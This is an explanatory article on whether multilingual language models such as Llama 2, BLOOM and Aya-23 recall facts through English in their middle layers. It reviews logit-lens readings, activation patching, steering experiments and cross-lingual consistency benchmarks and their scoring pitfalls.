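# Do multilingual language models recall facts through English?

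## What would it mean for a model to recall a fact through English?

Multilingual language models are neural networks that learn to predict text in many languages, and people ask them factual questions in most of those languages. The same model can give different answers to the same question in different languages. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023. Asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the model answered 多伦多, which is Toronto. But before the model produced this answer, the researchers could read off the correct one, "Ottawa", in its middle layers, in English and not in Chinese.

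An obvious explanation is that the model looked the fact up in English and then mistranslated it, but a model can show "Ottawa" in its middle layers without doing this. The idea is popular. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2023 news report that describes the machine as thinking in English and translating the conversation into Estonian at the last moment. The idea also has some basis, since earlier researchers got good results by translating a question into English, having the model answer it, and translating the answer back. English then serves as a pivot language, an intermediate step between a question and an answer in another language. Explaining how "Ottawa" can appear without this step requires knowing what a middle layer holds and how researchers read it.

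### From a question to the next word

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Many common English words are single tokens, but much other text is split into pieces. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) mention in *PatchLens* that "Colosseum" takes four tokens in a later Llama model. The model starts with one vector, a list of numbers, for each token. In the smallest Llama 2, which has 7 billion parameters, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in that model and 80 in the largest Llama 2. A token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector the model holds for that token after that layer.

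A layer does not replace the hidden state. It adds something to it:

h(l) = h(l−1) + f(l)

Here h(l) is the token's hidden state after layer l, and f(l) is the layer's contribution, which it computes only from the previous states of that token and the tokens before it. The hidden state is therefore a running sum. After layer 20, it is the starting vector plus twenty contributions, some of which carry information from earlier in the sentence.

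To predict the next token, the model multiplies the last token's final hidden state by the output matrix. This matrix has one row for every token in the vocabulary, so the multiplication gives one score per token, and the score is high when the hidden state points in much the same direction as the token's row. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(t) = exp(score of t) / sum of exp(score of u) over all tokens u

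In this formula, the ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores. A token that scores 3 points higher than another is about 20 times as probable, because exp(3) is about 20. If the answer needs more than one token, the model appends the chosen token to its input and runs again.

Research on factual recall describes a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Canada, capital and Ottawa. The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model must produce the object. Wang and colleagues worded their questions so that the object comes at the end ("What is the capital of Canada? The answer is:"), and in Llama 2 the last token of such a prompt is typically the colon. Over 32 layers, the model has to turn the vector for that colon into one that produces the beginning of a city's name. Information about Canada can affect the answer only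 if it reaches that position.

### Reading a hidden state and moving one

With the logit lens, researchers apply the output step too early. They take a hidden state h from a middle layer, treat it as though it were the final one, and compute

softmax(W_U norm(h))

where W_U is the output matrix and norm is the rescaling that the model itself performs before its output step. This gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, roughly what the model would output if it had to stop at that layer. Nothing guarantees a sensible result. A network could in principle keep its intermediate results in coordinates that the output matrix cannot read. But because each layer only adds to a running sum, the coordinates tend to stay put, and from somewhere around the middle layers the lens usually gives words that fit the context. Wang and colleagues found "Ottawa" this way.

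The lens misses part of the hidden state. As Wendler and colleagues point out, much of a hidden state can lie nearly at right angles to the rows of the output matrix. That part hardly affects the scores, but later layers can still use it. The language the lens shows is also in doubt, because *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) got three different mixes of languages from the same hidden states with three reading methods.

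Activation patching is a way to find out what the model uses. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some of a model's internal values during one run with values saved from a run on a different input. (The literature also calls it causal tracing or interchange intervention.) It takes three runs: one on a source prompt, one on a target prompt, and a last one on the target prompt with a hidden state replaced:

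h(target prompt, layer l) := h(source prompt, layer l)

The model completes this last run from layer l onwards, and the researchers check whether the output has changed. If it has moved towards the source prompt's answer, the copied state was enough to cause the shift. If it hasn't changed, the relevant information was somewhere else.

Lincroft and colleagues copy a hidden state from a prompt about the city of the Eiffel Tower into a prompt about the city of the Colosseum. They take the state from the word "Tower" at layer 20, where the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. The copied state still changes the answer from Rome to Paris, so the top word under the lens can be a poor guide to how a state will affect the answer.

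Patching between languages can also show whether the copied state carries the output language along with the answer. Suppose the source prompt asks in Chinese for the capital of the United Kingdom, and the target prompt asks in Spanish for the capital of Japan. If the patched run outputs "Londres", the state carried the city but not the language. If it outputs 伦敦, the Chinese for London, the state carried both. If it still outputs "Tokio", the copied state did not carry the answer at that layer.

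### Three hypotheses

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, distinguish three kinds of space in which a model might do its main work. For factual recall they come to the following:

- The English-space hypothesis: the model retrieves the object in a form that belongs to English, or more generally to whichever language dominates its training text.
- The neutral-space hypothesis: the model retrieves the object in a form common to all languages, a shared representation, and keeps track of the language separately.
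- The separate-space hypothesis: each language has its own representation of the fact, and the language of the question decides which one the model uses.

Schut and colleagues argue for the English-space hypothesis, but *Shared Doubt* (2026) still finds no consensus on whether models map their input to one particular language or to regions that languages share. The hypotheses lead to different predictions.

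| Hypothesis | Logit lens in the middle layers | Patching between languages | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-space | The object in English, whatever the language of the question | Works, and works best with states from English prompts | Other languages seldom succeed where English fails; extra errors arise on the way into and out of the English-like space |
| Neutral-space | The object in a similar mix of languages for every question, leaning towards the commonest training language | Works about equally well from any language, and with an average over several | A missing fact is missing in every language; other errors arise in understanding the question or wording the answer |
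| Separate-space | The object in the language of the question | Fails, or brings the source language along; an average over languages is unusable | Each language has its own gaps, which follow what its training text covered |

The logit lens only partly distinguishes these hypotheses. In a model that has learned almost entirely from English, a neutral representation would probably also lie closest to English words, so the English-space and neutral-space hypotheses both predict "Ottawa" in Llama 2. That result is harder to reconcile with the separate-space hypothesis, which gives no reason for an English word to appear midway through processing a Chinese question.

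Patching is the better test, although copying a single state is not enough. In the London example, an output of 伦敦 could mean that city and language are fused in one representation. It could also mean that they are two independent parts of one vector, both of which the copy carries over. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, found a way round this. Suppose that a hidden state is the sum of a part for the concept and a part for the language. For the capital of Canada, that would be

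h(question in English) = Ottawa part + English part

h(question in Dutch) = Ottawa part + Dutch part

If concept and language are separate, the average of the two is the Ottawa part plus a blend of the language parts, and the model should still be able to use the concept. If they are fused, there is no common Ottawa part. The average then mixes language-bound versions of the concept, and patching it in should damage the answer.

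Averaging tests the separate-space hypothesis, but it does little to distinguish an English space from a neutral one, because states from all languages could lie in the same English-like region and averaging them would still work. To distinguish the two, Schut and colleagues test whether the source language matters. In a neutral space, an intervention built from Dutch text should work about as well as one built from English text. If the English one works better even when the output is Dutch, that supports the English-space hypothesis.

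The predictions about errors are less precise because errors also depend on the training text. If facts sit in an English-like space, a model should seldom recall a fact in Swahili that it can't recall in English. There should be many such facts if each language has its own space, especially facts about local matters. The Toronto answer fits both the English-space and the neutral-space hypothesis, because Wang and colleagues trace it to the last layers, where the model turns the retrieved object into a Chinese word.

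The same hypothesis may also not hold for every step of recall. For instance, a model could identify the subject differently depending on the language of the question, but retrieve the object the same way in every language. An experiment on one step therefore doesn't show which hypothesis holds for the other.

### Reading as English and translating through English

Translation in the ordinary sense would mean that the model first forms the English word and later layers then work from it to the Chinese one. A hidden state can read as "Ottawa" without the model having formed the English word. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers hold concepts, and that these concepts are biased towards English. On their account, the hidden state lies closer to the English word's row in the output matrix than to the Chinese word's row because the model saw much more English in training, and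 the last layers turn the concept into Chinese without going through the English word.

A hidden state that favors English only slightly can look entirely English. Suppose a state gives "Ottawa" a score of 12, the first token of its Chinese name a score of 9, and all other tokens far lower scores. The lens then shows about 95% for the English word and 5% for the Chinese one, although the state scores both highly. A chart that prints only the top word at each layer would show just the English word.

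The two accounts differ in what information a model would lose. French distinguishes a *fleuve*, a river that runs into the sea, from a *rivière*, which usually runs into another river. If a model passed through the English word "river" and kept nothing else, it would have no basis for choosing between the two French words. A concept that is only biased towards English could preserve the difference. Capital cities are a poor test for this loss, because a city rarely has two names to choose between.

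Another drawback of city names is that several languages can spell them the same way. "Ottawa" is also the city's name in German and Dutch, so the word alone shows only that the state does not read as Chinese. Schut and colleagues have the same problem with words such as "water", which English and Dutch share, and count them separately. The evidence that Llama 2's "Ottawa" is English comes from the model's training data and from the other words that appear in its middle layers.

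### English-centric and balanced models

Llama 2 is the standard example of an English-centric model. According to figures cited by Wendler and colleagues, its training text is 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. The whole corpus is two trillion tokens, so it still contains about 2.6 billion tokens of Chinese, but it has almost 700 times as much English.

The usual balanced model for comparison is BLOOM, released in 2022 by BigScience, an open research collaboration. Wang and colleagues put the English share of its training text at 31.3%. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023), which documents that text, gives 30.03% for English, less than twice the 16.16% for Simplified Chinese, followed by French at 12.9% and Spanish at 10.85%. The English found in Llama 2's middle layers ought to fade in BLOOM if it merely reflects the training text, but not if models need English as a pivot for some other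 reason.

The comparison is imperfect because BLOOM is balanced only across the languages its makers included, and the 46 natural languages listed in *BLOOM* (2022) don't include Japanese, German or Russian. Wang and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, a BLOOM with 560 million parameters and a Llama 2 with 7 billion, so a difference between the two may have nothing to do with language.

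Both models are old, and few developers of newer ones publish each language's share of the training data. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, therefore estimated these shares by having models generate 100,000 sequences each without a prompt and identifying the language of each sequence. For the two Llama 2 models on which they could check the method, the estimated ranking of languages agreed fairly well with the published one (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80). For the widely used open models they examined, the estimated share of English was far higher than in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages that is about 40% English. This was true even of models designed to be multilingual.

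## How often does a model's answer depend on the language of the question?

The Toronto answer came from a model released in 2023, but models tested in 2026 still answer many questions correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Some of the most striking figures for this inconsistency partly reflect guessing or the number of languages tested. Even a reliable figure is weak evidence about how a model stores a fact.

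### The same facts in twelve languages

*PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) puts 58,807 facts into 12 languages. The facts come from Wikidata, a public database, and cover 14 relations, such as a building's architect or a person's country of citizenship. Each fact becomes a question with four options, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The wrong options are correct answers to other questions about the same relation. Most of the facts are used for training, and 2,039 form the test. The researchers compute the average log-probability the model gives to each option's tokens and count the highest-scoring option as its answer.

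OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model that the Allen Institute for AI trained mostly on English, scores 76% in English, 57% in Spanish, 37% in Russian and 28% in Chinese. In Arabic and Bengali it scores 26%, barely better than guessing. Qwen 2.5, a more multilingual model of the same size from Alibaba, scores lower in English (69%) but higher in Spanish (58%), Chinese (49%) and Bengali (33%).

Both models were right in some languages and wrong in others for most facts, but random guessing would produce a similar result. OLMo 2 picked the right option in all 12 languages for 1.7% of the facts and a wrong one in all 12 for 1.5%. Its results were mixed for the other 96.8%, and Qwen 2.5's were mixed for 93.0%. Random guessing would also give mixed results for 96.8% of the facts, because it would be wrong in all 12 languages for 0.75^12, or 3.2%, and right in all 12 for almost none. The 1.7% that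 OLMo 2 got right in every language is more informative. It amounts to about 35 facts, whereas a model with OLMo 2's accuracy in each language would get less than one fact right in all 12 if its successes in different languages were unrelated.

Von Rad and colleagues also tested both models on KLAR, a set of 2,619 facts in 17 languages that Wang and colleagues assembled for their study of Llama 2 and BLOOM. The models had to write their answers, so guessing mattered less. OLMo 2 scored 63% in English, 40% in French, 10% in Chinese and 3% in Persian. Qwen 2.5 scored 76% in English and 7% in Persian.

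### Facts that only one language documents

If a model names the right architect in both German and Japanese, the reason may be that its training text contained the fact in both languages. In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out by looking for articles that appeared in only one of 12 Wikipedias. They had Google's Gemini model write a question from each article, and had people check the questions and their translations. One question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. The answer is Tobias Meister, who has an article only in the German Wikipedia. The set has 384 questions, each in all 12 languages.

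Their transfer score is the share of questions answered correctly in the source language (the language of the original article) that the model also answers correctly in another language. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 65% and GPT-4o 67%. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score ranged from 23.5% (Portuguese to Japanese) to 100% (German to Indonesian), although the 100% figure is based on at most 16 questions.

The design assumes that if a Wikipedia has no article on a subject, the rest of the web in that language has little about it. This can't always hold, since an English film forum may well mention Meister. Where it fails, the score overstates transfer. But not all of the low scores reflect missing facts. When the prompt named the source language, the transfer score of the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 62% to 70%.

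*Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent ECLeKTic results for 20 model configurations. The figures selected here are percentages.

| Model | Right in source language | Right in other languages | Transfer score | HAT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5 | 60.5 | 78.0 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 65.7 | 52.3 | 68.0 | 74.2 |
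| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.5 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 73.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 61.0 | 82.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.6 | 18.0 | 53.5 | 80.1 |

The last column is there because the transfer score has a flaw. A model's answers vary from run to run. Take a model that answers every question correctly in half of its runs, whatever the language. Language makes no difference to its accuracy, yet its transfer score is 50%, because only half of the questions that it happens to get right in the source language also come out right elsewhere. Now let the questions range evenly from hopeless to certain, and let s be the share of runs in which the model gets a question right. With no language gap at all, the transfer score is

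∫ s·s ds / ∫ s ds = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. On its own, then, Claude Opus 4.7's 67% would be compatible with perfect transfer.

For the hardness-adjusted transfer (HAT) score, Bajpai and colleagues ask each question ten times in each language and fit a straight line through the origin:

share right in other languages = m × share right in the source language

The slope m is the score. For Claude Opus 4.7 it is about 74%, so if the model always answers a question correctly in the source language, it should answer correctly about 74% of the time in other languages. OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS models show how the measures differ. The larger one has a much better transfer score, mostly because it has learned more facts, but the two models' HAT scores are nearly the same.

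The gap is larger when the languages use different scripts. The HAT score on ECLeKTic, averaged over all the models, is 79% between languages that share a script and 62% between languages that don't. The two figures are almost equal on translated math problems, at 90% and 89%. So a different script doesn't generally stop these models from understanding a question, and the difficulty seems specific to recalling facts.

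Gemini 3 Flash also does better when it reasons in writing before it answers. On ECLeKTic questions asked in a language other than the source language, about 96% of the tokens in that reasoning are English. The model thus reasons mostly in English between question and answer, although Bajpai and colleagues did not see it translate whole questions first. This written reasoning does not show whether something similar happens in the hidden states of a model that answers at once.

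### How many questions get mixed results

An average can hide the results for individual questions. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, counted these results for two mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of the many subnetworks in a layer. They used ECLeKTic, MultiLoKo (obscure questions translated from English by people), and the prehistory questions from Global MMLU, a translated exam. The models had to write short answers.

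| Questions | Languages | Model | Right in all | Wrong in all | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLeKTic (383) | 12 | GLM-4.5-Air | 9 | 172 | 202 |
| | | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6 | 221 | 156 |
| MultiLoKo (250) | 31 | GLM-4.5-Air | 0 | 92 | 158 |
| | | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0 | 111 | 139 |
| Global MMLU, prehistory (150) | 42 | GLM-4.5-Air | 0 | 28 | 122 |
| | | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0 | 26 | 124 |

GLM-4.5-Air answered 211 ECLeKTic questions correctly in at least one language but got 202 of those (96%) wrong in at least one other. On the other two sets, neither model answered any question correctly in every language.

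These are hard questions, and answering correctly in every language is a demanding standard when there are 42. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering a question correctly in each language, independently of the others. It would be right in all 12 languages for 54% of questions, but in all 42 for only 12%. The share of mixed results would rise from 46% to 88% with no change in the model. The table therefore supports the claim that inconsistency is common on obscure facts, but its rows can't be compared with one another.

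### Accuracy, overlap and RankC

Accuracy per language shows how well a model serves the speakers of each language. It doesn't show whether the model succeeds on the same facts in both. For that, Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *X-FACTR*, used the overlap of correct answers:

overlap = facts right in both languages / facts right in at least one

Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 facts and gets 700 right in English, 400 in Korean and 350 in both. It gets 700 + 400 − 350 = 750 right in at least one language, so the overlap is 350/750, or 47%. With these scores, the overlap could be at most 400/700, or 57%, even if every fact the model got right in Korean were also right in English. The 47% is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that the model keeps most of its knowledge separately for each language. If success in one language were independent of success in the other,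 the model would get 0.7 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 280 facts right in both and 820 in at least one, an overlap of 34%. The model's 47% is a little over halfway from independence to the maximum.

A single store of facts could produce the same numbers. A model might hold 750 facts in a form common to both languages and fail to retrieve 50 of them when asked in English. When asked in Korean, it might get 350 wrong, either because it fails to retrieve the fact or because it retrieves it but produces the wrong Korean word. The overlap would again be 47%. A high overlap would not prove that there is one store either, because two separate stores would hold many of the same facts if the training text in both languages repeated the same well-known ones.

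The overlap also doesn't show how the results differ by direction. Of the 400 facts that the model gets right in Korean, it gets 350 (88%) right in English. Of the 700 that it gets right in English, it gets only 350 (50%) right in Korean. The transfer score for ECLeKTic separates the two directions.

Early tests found low accuracy and little overlap between the facts models recalled in different languages. Jiang and colleagues tested models in 23 languages. Accuracy was below 15% even in English and Spanish, and almost half of the recalled facts came out in only one language. The highest overlap for multilingual BERT, an early Google model, was 34%, between English and Dutch. *Multilingual LAMA* (2021) widened the test to 53 languages and found a clear gap in accuracy between English and languages such as Japanese and Thai. The paper interpreted this gap as a sign that multilingual BERT did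 not store its knowledge independently of language, but as the Korean example shows, a gap in accuracy alone can't establish this.

The overlap ignores wrong answers, although a model that gives the same wrong answer in two languages is consistent in a sense. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, therefore proposed RankC, which compares how a model ranks a fixed list of N candidate answers in each language. For one question q and its translation q′,

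consistency(q, q′) = sum over j from 1 to N of w(j) × P@j

w(j) = exp(N − j) / sum over k from 1 to N of exp(N − k)

P@j is the share of candidates that appear in both top-j lists, and the weights w(j) make the top of the list count most. RankC is the average over all questions. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) still uses the measure with the same definition.

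The paper's worked example is a question about the original language of *The Godfather*. In English, the model ranks the candidates Italian, English, Russian. In Spanish, it ranks them Italian, Russian, English. The top answers agree, so P@1 is 1. The top two share one candidate, so P@2 is 1/2, and P@3 is 1 because both lists contain all three. With weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the consistency score is 0.88, which is high even though the model's top answer is wrong in both languages.

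RankC scores are easy to misread because they depend on the number of candidate answers. With ten candidates, a model that always gives the same top answer in both languages scores at least 63%, while two random rankings score about 16% on average. With four, random rankings score about 38%. Qi and colleagues found averages between 23% and 32% with about ten candidates per question, which is closer to chance than to the 63% minimum for always agreeing on the top answer. OLMo 2 scores 57% and Qwen 2.5 scores 62% on PolyFact, but its questions have only four options, so these higher scores don't show that models have become more consistent.

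### Scoring traps

A model that prefers common answers can seem to know facts consistently across languages. When von Rad and colleagues checked a draft of their questions, they found that they could get 70% right by always picking the option that was most often the correct answer to other questions. This shortcut works equally well in every language. After they chose new wrong options, it scored 29%.

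Many studies check only the first token of an answer. Wang and colleagues asked BLOOM in Chinese which continent the Vinson Massif is on. The model answered 南美洲 (South America), but the correct answer is 南极洲 (Antarctica). Both begin with the same token, so a first-token check would count the wrong answer as correct. Wang and colleagues therefore score the whole answer, and they reject RankC because they think it depends only on the next token. This is true of some ways of computing RankC, but for models like BLOOM, Qi and colleagues describe a score that averages over every token of the completed sentence.

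Some questions have several correct answers, such as those about a country's neighbors or the nationality of a person who has two, so a model can answer differently in each language without being wrong. Jiang and colleagues accept any correct answer, while Wang and colleagues leave out these types of question. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, sampled answers repeatedly from four models in six languages and measured how much the mix of answers shifted with the language, on a scale where 0 means no shift. The average was 0.41 for a person's occupation and 0.40 for their city of origin, but only 0.13 for capitals. Inconsistency on occupations is therefore much weaker evidence of a recall failure than inconsistency on capitals.

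A bad translation can make a model seem not to know a fact that it knows. When von Rad and colleagues had a language model review their non-English test questions, it found defects in 3.9% of them. Some translations treated a proper name as an ordinary word, and hundreds of Arabic questions about citizenship asked for a municipality instead of a country. The researchers repaired the confirmed defects and later dropped another 484 test facts. Errors on this scale can't explain a drop from 76% to 28%, but they could account for a difference of a few percentage points between two languages.

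The spelling of names can raise or lower a model's score. A model that produces only English names still gets credit in German for "Ottawa", which both languages spell the same way, but in Spanish it is marked wrong for writing "London" when the answer key has "Londres". Von Rad and colleagues found that OLMo 2 often gives the right answer in English when the question is in another language that uses the Latin alphabet. Shared spelling may also raise RankC. For the languages that a 3-billion-parameter BLOOM officially supports, Qi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between the RankC of two languages and the share of word pieces they have in common. Some of that correlation may arise because the model shares facts between related languages, but the correlation alone can't separate this from the effect of shared spelling.

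## What words can be read from the middle layers?

A model's answers don't show how it reached them, so researchers use the logit lens to look for words in its middle layers. Much of the evidence comes from ordinary words such as "flower", because researchers can pick ones whose translations differ in every language they test.

### Single words in Llama 2

Wendler and colleagues tested all three sizes of Llama 2. The lens gives probabilities for tokens, and one token often belongs to several languages. "An", for instance, is common in English, French and German. So they needed prompts whose next token was obvious and could come from only one language. Chinese suited them best, because it has many single-token words and does not use spaces. They searched Llama 2's vocabulary for single-token Chinese words whose English translation is also a single token, and found 139, mostly nouns. For each,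 the lens directly gives the probability of the Chinese word and of the English one.

They then translated the words into German, French and Russian, and dropped any translation that began with the same token as the English word. This left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. Only 43% of the German words, 55% of the French and 13% of the Russian are single tokens. For the rest, the lens can show only how the word begins, so the researchers added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin it.

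They used the words in three tasks:

- Translation: the prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as *fleur*, for the model to translate (花).
- Repetition: the layout is the same but with Chinese on both sides, so the model only has to copy the last word.
- Cloze: the prompt gives a definition with the word missing, such as one for something that people give as a gift and that grows in gardens. Two solved examples come first.

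The cloze task is closest to factual recall, because the model has to supply a word that the prompt describes but does not contain.

The three model sizes behave alike in translation into Chinese and in the Chinese cloze task. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English one has any noticeable probability. The lens spreads its probability over much of the vocabulary there, with an entropy of about 14 bits, equivalent to an even choice among 16,000 tokens. Around the middle, the English word's probability rises sharply and the entropy drops, in the largest model to between 1 and 2 bits, or an even choice among two to four tokens. The Chinese word's probability grows slowly, overtakes that of the English word, and rises sharply in about the last five layers. When the largest model, which has 80 layers, translates into Chinese, the English word is more probable than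 the Chinese one from about layer 41 to layer 70.

The repetition task gave a partial exception. Copying a word requires no translation, yet in German, French and Russian the probability of the English word still rises first. In Chinese, the probabilities of the Chinese and English words rise together. Wendler and colleagues suggest that this is because all their Chinese words are single tokens, so models may rely less on English where a language has its own tokens for whole words. But tokenization can't be the whole explanation, because the same single-token words still came out in English first in the translation and cloze tasks.

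The curves track only two versions of each word, so they could not show whether a third language was present. This may not matter much for a model trained on 90% English text, but researchers later had to track more languages for models with a different training mix.

### Words in free text

We can learn little from a list of nouns about how a model writes a sentence. Schut and colleagues had four newer models write 720 sentences each and checked every word. When Llama 3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat, its middle layers showed "water", "lake" and "sun" for *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*, but no English words for *du* and *le*. In a Dutch sentence about people growing their own food, "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote the Dutch verb *kweken*.

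To count such cases, the researchers collected the English words that the lens showed for each generated word. OpenAI's GPT-4o then picked the closest one and graded the match from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 (a close synonym) or 5 (an exact translation) counted as routing through English. In the examples they gave GPT-4o, "turned" is an exact match for the Dutch *bleek* ("turned out"), but "vessel" gets only a 3 for *vaas* ("vase"). The researchers checked 100 grades by hand. The table gives the percentage of generated words that counted as routed and the number of languages each model was trained on, according to Schut and colleagues.

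| Model | Training languages | Dutch | French | German | Mandarin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 72 | 67 | 72 | 71 | 70 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69 | 63 | 71 | 69 | 68 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 51 | 57 | 58 | 55 | 55 |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 58 | 49 | 50 | 41 | 50 |

How often a word appears in English first depends heavily on its part of speech. Nouns and verbs often do, while prepositions, determiners and conjunctions seldom do in Llama 3.1 and Aya-23. This is plausible, since the choice between *le* and *la* depends on the gender of a French noun, and English has no equivalent choice.

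These percentages measure how often an English equivalent appeared at all. They don't show whether it was more probable than the word in the output language, because GPT-4o saw only English candidates. Aya-23's 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of its words passed through English alone, or that the other half passed through some other language.

Words that two languages spell alike also raise the count. Schut and colleagues mark the share of routed words that shared spelling could explain, but their rule for matching spellings may be too strict. Of the 75 words behind their prompts, they count 14 as the same in Dutch and English and none as the same in German and English, although the German words *Bus*, *Hand* and *Film* differ from the English ones only in their capital letter. But shared spelling can't explain the Mandarin results, which range from 41% to 71%.

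Models trained on more languages route less through English on average, but the results for individual languages fit this pattern less well. Dutch is one of Aya-23's training languages and not one of Llama 3.1's, yet Aya-23 routes more of its Dutch through English (58% compared with 51%). Schut and colleagues also note that Mixtral and Llama 3.1 still differ even though French and German are well represented in both. They suggest that smaller models route more, but Aya-23 has half as many parameters as Llama 3.1 and routes less on average.

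### Steering with English sentences

To find out whether the English-like states affect the output, Schut and colleagues changed them. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a hidden state to push the output towards a topic:

h(layer l) := h(layer l) + γ v

v = h(love) − h(hate)

Here v is the difference between the hidden states for sentences about love and those for sentences about hate, and γ sets how strongly v is applied. The researchers built such vectors from sentences in five languages. They also added a second vector for the output language, so that a topic vector built from English could steer a Dutch sentence without turning it into English. A trial succeeded if the sentence contained the target word and did not become repetitive or nonsensical.

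The English vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in, and they worked at more layers. Schut and colleagues take this as evidence for the English-space hypothesis.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because vectors for the same topic from different languages pointed in much the same direction. Their cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The English vectors could be better estimates of a shared direction, because the models have seen more English and their tokenizers split English words into fewer tokens. In Llama 3.1, the English words on the list average 1.4 tokens, and those in the other four languages average 1.8 to 2.1. A concept spread over more tokens may give a noisier vector.

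Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) found a smaller advantage for English vectors, which, according to Schut and colleagues, did as well as vectors from the output language or slightly better. Wu and colleagues propose the semantic hub hypothesis, which says that a model shares representations of meaning across languages and even across kinds of data, such as text and images. These shared representations could still be biased towards English, so the hypothesis is compatible with both the steering results and the English words found with the lens.

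### Models trained on more Japanese, Chinese or French

If English appears because it dominates the training text, another dominant language should be able to take its place. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues tested this in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) with three models of 13 billion parameters: Llama 2; Swallow, which is Llama 2 trained further on mostly Japanese text; and LLM-jp, which was trained from the start on equal amounts of English and Japanese.

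Japanese and Chinese share many characters, so the researchers chose 166 words that the two languages write differently, such as 原則 and 原则 for "principle". (*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a study of models that reason in Japanese, could not tell the two languages apart token by token and reported only English against everything else.) Many of the words take several tokens, so Zhong and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of the tokens:

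P(word) = p(1) × p(2) × … × p(n)

Each p is the probability the lens assigns to a token at the same layer, given the correct tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities puts words with more tokens at a disadvantage. For example, a two-token word with 70% for each token scores 49%.

| Model | Training text | Japanese tasks | French tasks | Chinese tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2,000 billion tokens, 90% English, 0.1% Japanese | English | English | English |
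| Swallow | Llama 2's, then 100 billion tokens, 90% Japanese, 10% English | English and Japanese | Both, English higher | Both, English higher |
| LLM-jp | 300 billion tokens, half English, half Japanese | Japanese | English higher | Japanese higher |

The last three columns give the languages that the lens shows in the middle layers. In LLM-jp, the most informative case, the middle layers lean towards Japanese when the answer has to be in Chinese and towards English when it has to be in French. Japanese and English have equal shares of the training text, so the amount of text can't explain the difference. Zhong and colleagues point instead to similarity between languages. The result also shows that an intermediate language need not be English, even in a model trained on as much English as Japanese.

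Swallow shows that a language's share of all the training text is a poor measure of its influence. Counting Llama 2's original training, only about 4% of Swallow's training text was Japanese and 86% was English. Japanese still has a noticeable probability in its middle layers, perhaps because the Japanese text came last in training. Swallow is also an exception to the similarity rule, because Japanese is more probable when it translates Chinese into French than when it translates French into Chinese. Zhong and colleagues suspect that French–Chinese word pairs in the training text are responsible, but say that this would be hard to verify.

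Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, extended the comparison to models specialized in Chinese, French and Arabic. For each of the four languages, they gave a cloze task in that language to one English-centric model with further training and one model trained on a balanced mix from the start. Most of the models with further training still relied mainly on English. The balanced models relied mainly on their own language, except for the French model Lucie-7B, which sometimes preferred English. The researchers attribute this to words that exist in both French and English.

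The translation tests show that the source language matters too. In the balanced models, a language close to the source rises first, then one close to the target, and then the target itself. If LLM-jp were translating from French into Chinese, the order would be English, Japanese, Chinese.

### Several languages at once

In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) tracked 13 languages across 54 translation tasks in the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya-23, whose training mix they describe as balanced. When it translates from English into Chinese, several languages appear in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which is neither the source nor the target, though English still ranks highest. In Llama 3.1, English dominates until the final layers and few other languages appear. A version of Llama 2 trained further on Chinese, with 20,000 tokens added to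 its vocabulary, shows mostly Chinese.

Translating from English is a poor test of whether a model needs English, because the English word is in the prompt. In the study's wider comparison, which covers other language pairs, the readings changed significantly for 12 of the 13 languages when they were the output language, but for only 7 when they were the input language. However, the study compared areas under the probability curves. If those areas include the last layers, where the output language has to appear, they exaggerate its influence on the middle layers.

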